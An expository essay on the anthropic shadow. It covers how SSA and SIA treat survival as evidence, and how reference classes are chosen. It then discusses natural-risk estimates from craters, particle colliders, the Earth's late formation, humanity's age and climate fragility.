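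*Anthropics over-simplified* turns this into a rule of thumb that anthropic theories disagree about priors but not about updates. In its example, somebody enters a bunker in 1956 thinking that the chance of nuclear war is 25 per cent if the Cold War is stable and 75 per cent if it is unstable. If this person comes out in 2020 and finds that there has been no war, they should multiply their odds of stability by three under any of the theories.

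Ordinary updating already takes luck into account, though people may still feel that the Cold War was more dangerous than our survival suggests and that we were lucky. We may have survived a very dangerous period, or we may have been lucky enough to live in a world where the danger was small. In Taylor's example, the second kind of luck is 90 times as probable as the first.

Taylor also reports an independent objection from Michael Vassar. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, who would rebuild. If such wars were common, most people would live after the first one and would find traces of mass death in the ground. We have found none, which is a reason to doubt that we live in a war-prone world even if our survival were not evidence either way.

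### When the shadow returns

Taylor assumed a single inhabited world. If there are many, the answer depends on whether the worlds differ in their risks or share one unknown risk. The calculations below use Taylor's survival rates of 1 per cent and 90 per cent, but the arithmetic is not taken from any of the works discussed.

Suppose first that 100 war-prone worlds and 100 stable ones exist together, with equal populations, and each goes through a Cold War. On average, people survive on one of the war-prone worlds and 90 of the stable ones. Under either SSA or SIA, a survivor who doesn't know which kind of world they live on should favour the stable kind by 90 to 1. The existence of other worlds makes no difference to the result.

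Now suppose that there are 1,000 worlds. Either all are war-prone and about 10 have survivors, or all are stable and about 900 do. In either case, there will almost certainly be survivors somewhere. If the reference class contains only people who live after a Cold War, every member is a survivor whichever hypothesis is true. Under SSA, being a survivor is therefore no evidence for either hypothesis, and the probability of high risk stays at 50 per cent. This is the anthropic shadow, and it resembles Moss's picture of someone drawing worlds until a blue sky turns up. SIA still favours the stable hypothesis by 90 to 1, because 90 times as many people are in our position if it is true.

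SSA gives other answers if the class also includes people who lived before the war:

| Theory and reference class | Odds favouring low risk | Probability of high risk |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, only people after the war | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| SSA, everyone, with 1,000 people after a survived war for each one before | 1.1 to 1 | 48% |
| SSA, everyone, with equal numbers before and after | 48 to 1 | 2.0% |
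| SSA, everyone, with 100 people before for each one after | 89 to 1 | 1.1% |
| SIA, any of these classes | 90 to 1 | 1.1% |

The second row is close to the first because of the doomsday argument. If life usually has a long and populous future, we are surprisingly early, and under SSA that favours the hypothesis on which few worlds have such a future. The fourth row is close to the SIA result because the people before the war outnumber everyone else, and their number is the same on both hypotheses.

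Finnveden found a small effect of this kind in the forum discussion of Thomas's paper. In Trammell's example, where the yearly risk is either 1/2 or 1/10, adding a second planet with the same risk raises the probability of the higher risk from 35.7 to 38.5 per cent under SSA and leaves it unchanged under SIA. Trammell did not want to call this an anthropic shadow. He argued that under SSA the doomsday argument had already raised the probability of high risk in the first year, and that the second planet only stops that increase from disappearing completely. Finnveden accepted this, but thought that a reference class tied to one stage of history probably would produce an effect that deserved to be called an anthropic shadow.

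### Choosing the reference class

Crisford had reached the same class and considered it arbitrary. "Observers at our point in history" is clear enough in a toy model, but for real planets it might mean observers 4.5 billion years after their planet formed, 3.7 billion years after life began there, or 100,000 years after somebody first used language. The class also has to include aliens. Crisford then applied Bostrom's own standard to the anthropic shadow. In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom rejects the doomsday argument because it depends too heavily on one choice of reference class. The anthropic shadow seems to depend on such a choice too, although its class is unusually narrow and the doomsday argument's is unusually broad. Finnveden searched the 2010 paper and found no mention of reference classes or SSA.

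More recently, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) offered a general answer to the problem in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*. They argue that the choice of reference class does not affect the substantive conclusions, provided the class is large enough for the question. Their method, full indexical conditioning, uses the probability that a person with exactly your memories exists and is the one selected from the class. In their example, Alice was born in Wales and wants to know what share of the United Kingdom's people are Welsh. Her birthplace is evidence that the share is large, but only if her reference class includes at least the whole United Kingdom. If the class contained only Welsh people, the person selected would be Welsh whatever the share.

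The paper does not discuss the anthropic shadow, but its condition counts against the class that brings the shadow back, the class of people who live after the war. That class is too small for a question about how many people live to see that time. Brewer and colleagues similarly say that a person's survival of a worldwide calamity is some evidence that a large share of humanity survived.

Their argument concerns shares of a population, whereas a catastrophe rate is a chance per world, so the argument does not settle the rate on its own. The table shows that three classes containing everyone can still give very different odds for the rate. Estimating it also requires the number of people on each world before and after the disaster, which the argument does not provide.

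Another result from Brewer, Lewis and Goodman favours the anthropic shadow. They ask what we can infer from our existence about how often observers arise on suitable planets, and conclude that it mainly rules out theories on which there would probably be no observers anywhere. If there are a million suitable planets, we can infer that the chance per planet is unlikely to be far below one in a million, but little else. They do not extend this reasoning to a planet's chance of escaping sterilisation before observers evolve, but it would apply there too, because a planet sterilised that early adds nobody to any class of observers, however broad.

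This weakens Crisford's complaint for the hazards that the 2010 paper covers. Crisford's toy planets have the same population throughout their history, so the people who lived before a disaster can belong to the reference class. On the real Earth, most of the record dates from before there were people. For disasters that early, SSA can produce an anthropic shadow without an artificially narrow class, as long as there are many planets and they share one unknown rate. The shared rate is a demanding condition, and it fits vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would have the same rate everywhere, much better than volcanic eruptions, whose rate depends on the planet. Under SIA, there is no shadow in either case.

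### Habitable planets and safe planets

Trammell replied to Scott Alexander that our survival, like our planet's habitability, is evidence about the Earth and not about other planets. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a million planets have life, that 99.9 per cent of them are dangerous, and that life survives on 1 per cent of the dangerous planets and 90 per cent of the safe ones. Survivors will then live on 9,990 dangerous planets and 900 safe ones. Their survival does not show that safe planets are common, and most of them live on dangerous ones. Still, each survivor has reason to raise their estimate of the probability that their own planet is safe from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 12.

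Survivors can still estimate their own planet's catastrophe rate from its geological record without correcting for their survival. They would go wrong only if they applied that estimate to planets in general, because the planets with the highest rates are the least likely to have survivors to make an estimate.

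## Risk estimates from craters, planets and the age of our species

Correcting for the anthropic shadow has changed published estimates of natural risk by much less than the factor of 5.5 in the Toba example. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected a limit on the rate of cosmic catastrophes. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, tested a limit on natural threats to humanity. Both corrections were less than a factor of two, except under an assumption about human evolution that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find implausible.

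### Craters and asteroids

Ćirković and colleagues used the 2010 Earth Impact Database to plot craters by size and age. The corner of the plot for large, recent craters is empty, and the only clear outlier is Chicxulub, which is 65 million years old. They call the plot a possible illustration of the anthropic shadow and admit that many of the ages are poorly known.

The same gap could appear without any selection. If impacts as large as Chicxulub happen once in 100 million years on average, the chance of finding none in the last 10 million years is about 90 per cent. Erosion also biases the plot because it removes small craters first, so the old craters still visible are mostly large. To show that selection caused the gap, one would need to know how many large, recent craters to expect without selection, and the plot cannot provide that number.

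Asteroid surveys can be used to estimate impact risk without this bias. Astronomers count the objects whose orbits cross the Earth's and calculate how often they should hit, and that calculation doesn't depend on whether our ancestors survived. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite estimates of one impact every 500,000 years for asteroids at least 1 kilometre across, and one every 6 million years for those at least 5 kilometres across. Tegmark and Bostrom wrote in 2005 that direct measurements of impact rates are free from selection effects. The 2010 paper, which Bostrom co-wrote, lists impacts among the hazards in the shadow, but acknowledges in a footnote that surveys now matter more than craters for estimating the danger. It leaves open a slight possibility that surveys have missed a population of large, dark objects that can be detected only from their craters.

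The Moon's craters provide another check. The same population of objects hits the Moon, erosion there is far slower, and a large lunar impact would not have prevented us from evolving. If selection had reduced the number of large, recent craters on Earth, the Moon should have relatively more of them. In 2010, Ćirković and colleagues thought this comparison impractical because nobody could date a large set of lunar craters precisely and most of the big ones date from a bombardment about 4 billion years ago. Comparing only the sizes of craters would avoid the dating problem, but it would average over any changes in the impact rate.

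They do not offer a corrected impact rate to compare with the uncorrected one. For the very largest impacts, our survival limits how recently one can have happened. In their example, an object 100 kilometres across cannot have hit the Earth in the past 545 million years, because we would not be here if it had. If such impacts happened once every 180 million years on average, a gap that long would have a probability of only about 5 per cent. Anyone who accepts survival as evidence can therefore conclude that such impacts are probably less frequent.

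### Particle colliders

In 1983 the astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees asked whether a particle accelerator could set off vacuum decay. They noted that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, hit the Earth and the Moon with more energy than any near-future accelerator could reach, and that both have survived this for about 4.5 billion years. If the natural chance of disaster were, say, 10^-50 a year, even a tenfold increase from human experiments would be trivial.

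Ćirković objected in 2007 that this ignores observation selection, since nobody survives vacuum decay. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom repeated the objection in 2010 and found the same error in the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) Safety Assessment Group's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), because it cites the age of the solar system. The review also covers cosmic rays that strike neutron stars, white dwarfs and other distant bodies. If survival counts as evidence, Hut and Rees were entitled to use the Earth's survival as well, though some theories of self-locating belief might still deny that survival is evidence in the particular case of vacuum decay.

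Physicists have had more trouble with the difference in speed between the particles that cosmic rays produce and those that colliders produce. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is nearly at rest, so whatever the collision produces keeps moving fast and may pass straight through the Earth. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, and their products can be left almost at rest. A collider might therefore make a particle that does great harm, even if cosmic rays have made the same particle without doing any.

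Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, dealt with this problem for microscopic black holes. Physicists expect such black holes to evaporate almost at once, but Giddings and Mangano assumed for the sake of argument that they do not. A charged black hole would stop inside the Earth, so the Earth's survival is good evidence that charged ones are harmless. A neutral one might escape the Earth, but white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop it, and many of these stars have lasted a billion years or more.

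The argument turns on the distance at which gravity changes its behaviour. Colliders could make black holes only if space has extra dimensions, in which case gravity is stronger than usual below a certain distance:

- If that distance is less than about 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), a black hole in the Earth would grow too slowly to matter during the life of the solar system.
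- If it is more than about 15 ångströms, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

The two ranges overlap, so together they cover every case. Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars, and concluded that there was no significant risk. A white dwarf could vanish without harming anyone on Earth, so the result does not depend on how we account for our own survival.

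Evidence of this kind can still mislead for other reasons. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened near New York, physicists considered whether it might produce strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert everything they touch into more of the same. To allow for the difference in speed, they looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Galactic magnetic fields would slow any strangelets from these collisions, and newly forming stars would absorb them. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg cite this as a safety argument that was pivotal at the time but turned out to be flawed.

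### The late formation of the Earth

Tegmark and Bostrom wanted a limit that would hold for all natural catastrophes that permanently sterilise a planet. They started with objects whose loss we would have survived. None of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter in 4.6 billion years. Such a change might have released particles that also destroyed the Earth, leaving no one here to observe it, but evidence from planets around other stars and from stars more than 10 billion years old greatly reduces this concern.

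None of these checks work for vacuum decay. It would spread at the speed of light, so we could not see it destroy anything else before it reached us. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang.

Suppose that catastrophes strike at random, once in τ years on average. A region of space escapes for a time t with probability e^(−t/τ). If τ is short, few regions last long enough to form late planets, and nearly all observers live on planets that formed early. An observer's planet therefore has a formation date t with a probability proportional to

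f(t) · e^(−t/τ),

where f(t) is the rate at which habitable planets form. Tegmark and Bostrom took f(t) from a published model that already allows for supernovae and gamma-ray bursts. They did not need to know how long observers take to evolve. If that takes a further s years, the chance of escaping for the whole period is e^(−t/τ) · e^(−s/τ), and the second factor is the same for early and late planets.

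They then asked how likely an observer would be to live on a planet that formed as late as ours. The probability is under 5 per cent if τ is below 2.5 billion years, and under 0.1 per cent if τ is below 1.1 billion. Uncertainty about planet formation might shift these limits by about 20 per cent. The limits would be stricter if the calculation allowed for the danger growing over time, as bubbles of decay could reach us from a larger volume of space.

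The limit also applies to accelerators if the events they produce happen more often in nature. A safety report for RHIC estimated that they happen at least 1,000 times as often in nature. Dividing the limit of one catastrophe in a billion years by 1,000 gives a risk below 10^-12 a year. This estimate does not cover experiments that create conditions not found in nature.

Thomas did the calculation again without the correction. The universe is about 13.7 billion years old and no vacuum decay has reached us, which has a probability of e^(−13.7/τ) with τ in billions of years. This falls below 5 per cent when τ is less than about 4.5 billion years. The other figures in the last column come from the same formula:

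| Confidence level | Lower limit on τ from the Earth's late formation | Lower limit on τ without the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5 billion years | 4.5 billion years |
| 99% | 1.6 billion years | 3.0 billion years |
| 99.9% | 1.1 billion years | 2.0 billion years |

Thomas objects to the lower figures because Tegmark and Bostrom take the existence of observers for granted and consider only the additional evidence from the Earth's late formation. We know that the Earth formed, that observers evolved on it and that nothing has destroyed it since. If formation and evolution are independent of the catastrophe rate, the likelihood of all this evidence is proportional to e^(−13.7/τ).

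The correction thus weakens the limits by a factor of about 1.8. Without it, the upper limit on the accelerator risk would be about 5 × 10^-13 a year. The lower limits are still useful to people who think that our survival is no evidence about a rate shared by every region of space. They need only accept that we should expect to live on a fairly typical planet among those with observers.

### How long humans have lasted

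Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated the risk of human extinction from all natural causes, including unknown ones. They used the age of our species, which is at least 200,000 years according to fossils from Ethiopia. If the extinction rate is a constant μ per year, the probability of lasting t years is e^(−μt). They looked for rates that would make our survival much less likely than a very low rate of 1 in 100 million a year would.

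If the extinction risk is 1 in 87,000 a year, surviving for 200,000 years is only a tenth as likely as at the very low rate. If it is 1 in 14,000, survival is a millionth as likely. The researchers conclude that the true rate is probably below the first figure and almost certainly below the second. These figures compare likelihoods, so someone already convinced that the risk was high would need to weigh them against that conviction.

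They worried that scientists can only ever find a long history behind them, if becoming a scientist takes a species a long time. To test this they added a step they called observerhood, which could be language, writing or science, and considered only histories in which humans reach it before dying out. They tried four versions:

- Observerhood comes by chance, at a constant rate.
- It comes by chance, at a rate that rises over time.
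- It requires several chance steps in a row.
- It takes a fixed amount of time.

In the constant-rate version, the correction is bounded. As observerhood becomes extremely slow, the likelihood approaches (1 + μt)e^(−μt), and the extra factor of 1 + μt weakens the limits only slightly. This is because species at high risk of extinction usually reach observerhood early, if they reach it at all. If extinction typically came after 1,000 years and observerhood after a million, the few species that reached observerhood would typically do so after about 1,000 years, so their scientists would find a short history, unlike ours.

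A fixed time rules out such early success. If observerhood always took 195,000 years, only the last 5,000 years of our survival would count, and the limits would weaken by a factor of 40:

| Assumption about observerhood | Annual risk at a tenth of the likelihood | Annual risk at a millionth of the likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Constant rate, extremely slow | 1 in 52,000 | 1 in 12,000 |
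| Fixed time of 195,000 years | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 360 |

The versions with rising rates or many steps approach the last row as they make an early success less likely. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject these extreme cases. At one extinction in 10,000 years on average, humans would have a chance of only about 1 in 500 million of lasting 200,000 years. Explaining our history with such a rate requires believing that observers were even less likely than this to appear early, which they consider overconfident. They also note that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa up to 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

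Thomas thinks that even the mild correction is a mistake. It treats our having become observers as background, although a species in constant danger would probably never have got that far. It also leaves out that we became observers before now. Including both facts gives

Pr(observerhood by now | survival until now) × e^(−μt).

If the two processes are independent, the first factor does not depend on the extinction rate and affects every candidate rate equally. Even if becoming observers takes a fixed time, the limits then return to 1 in 87,000 and 1 in 14,000, the same figures that a Martian studying human fossils would reach.

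The choice of starting date affects the estimate much more than the constant-rate correction does. If the record begins with the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, the weaker limit falls from 1 in 87,000 to 1 in 870,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also compared their results with the extinction of other mammals, which has little to do with whether humans became scientists. The highest rate they cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for each species. These figures do not limit the risk from dangers that people have created or made worse, since our ancestors did not face them.

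Toby Ord also discusses the anthropic shadow in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on threats to humanity's future. According to Thomas, Ord says it leads to a form of survivorship bias. Ord's paper with Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall gives little reason to expect that bias to be large for natural extinction.

### Is the climate more fragile than its record suggests?

In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Turchin and two anonymous co-authors (2022) accept that, even allowing for the shadow, the next natural catastrophe is millions of years away in most plausible cases. They worry that a small human action could bring it forward. An overinflated balloon may last for a while if nobody touches it, but a pin will burst it at once. If the Earth has stayed habitable by luck, some part of the climate may be similarly fragile, and we would see no sign of this in the record.

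Turchin most fears a moist greenhouse, a hot and humid climate that one computer study found on a simulated planet covered in water. The planet's average temperature was 57 °C, compared with about 15 °C on the Earth today. The Earth has been about 15 °C warmer than now without tipping into such a climate, so an ordinary reading of the record would put the tipping point between 15 and 45 °C of further warming. Turchin divides both figures by ten and gets 1.5 to 4.5 °C.

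Turchin explains the factor of ten with a used car that has run for 300,000 miles. If only one car in 1,000 lasts that long, the number of surviving cars has halved about ten times, or once every 30,000 miles. The car then has an even chance of lasting another 30,000 miles, a tenth of the distance it has covered. If only one in a million lasts that long, the figure is 15,000 miles, so the answer changes little over a wide range of odds. Turchin assumes that a tolerance for warming shrinks in the same proportion as a remaining lifetime.

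The calculation assumes that survival was very unlikely. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum applied the same reasoning to a period about 250 million years ago when the Earth was 18 °C warmer. If the chance of surviving it was 1 in 1,000, the average further warming before disaster is 2.6 °C, but if the chance was one half, it is 26 °C. The commenter saw no reason to choose the lower chance, since we are still here. Turchin answered that 1 in 1,000 seemed reasonable but that the figure was hard to estimate.

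The commenter also pointed out that the simulated planet began about 6 °C warmer than the real Earth. Another study using a version of the same model, starting from a climate like ours, found the climate stable at carbon dioxide levels of at least 4,480 parts per million, 16 times the pre-industrial level. Burning all fossil fuels would bring the level to about 1,600. After allowing for the difference, Turchin put the tipping point at about 9 or 10 °C above pre-industrial temperatures.

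Turchin also posted *A Pin and a Balloon* on LessWrong, where a reader questioned whether surviving by luck implies fragility. A tank that survives a dozen battles because every shot missed is as strong as any other tank. An aircraft full of holes may still fly but break up on landing. Both survived by luck, but only the aircraft is fragile. Turchin agreed that the answer depends on how the catastrophe works. Gamma-ray bursts, for instance, involve no fragility, because nothing people do affects them.

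Turchin also discusses a sudden warming of at least 8 °C about 55 million years ago, after which temperatures returned to normal. He suggests that the warming may have had a 99 per cent chance of running out of control, and that we see only the history in which it did not. But if a 99 per cent chance and a 1 per cent chance were equally plausible beforehand, the recovery makes the 1 per cent chance 99 times as likely as the other.

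Turchin's better argument is that stable planets may be rare to begin with. If they are rare enough, most observers live on risky planets that survived by luck, even though survival is evidence of safety. He cites Toby Tyrrell's simulations of planetary climates, in which whether a planet stayed habitable depended partly on chance.

Another of his concerns does not depend on the anthropic shadow. Carbon dioxide is now rising unusually fast, and the seabed and permafrost may hold more frozen methane than they did 55 million years ago. Methane does not last long in the air, so a quick release warms the planet more than a slow one. Slower warming in the past could therefore be a poor guide to the present, even for an observer from another planet who had seen all of it.
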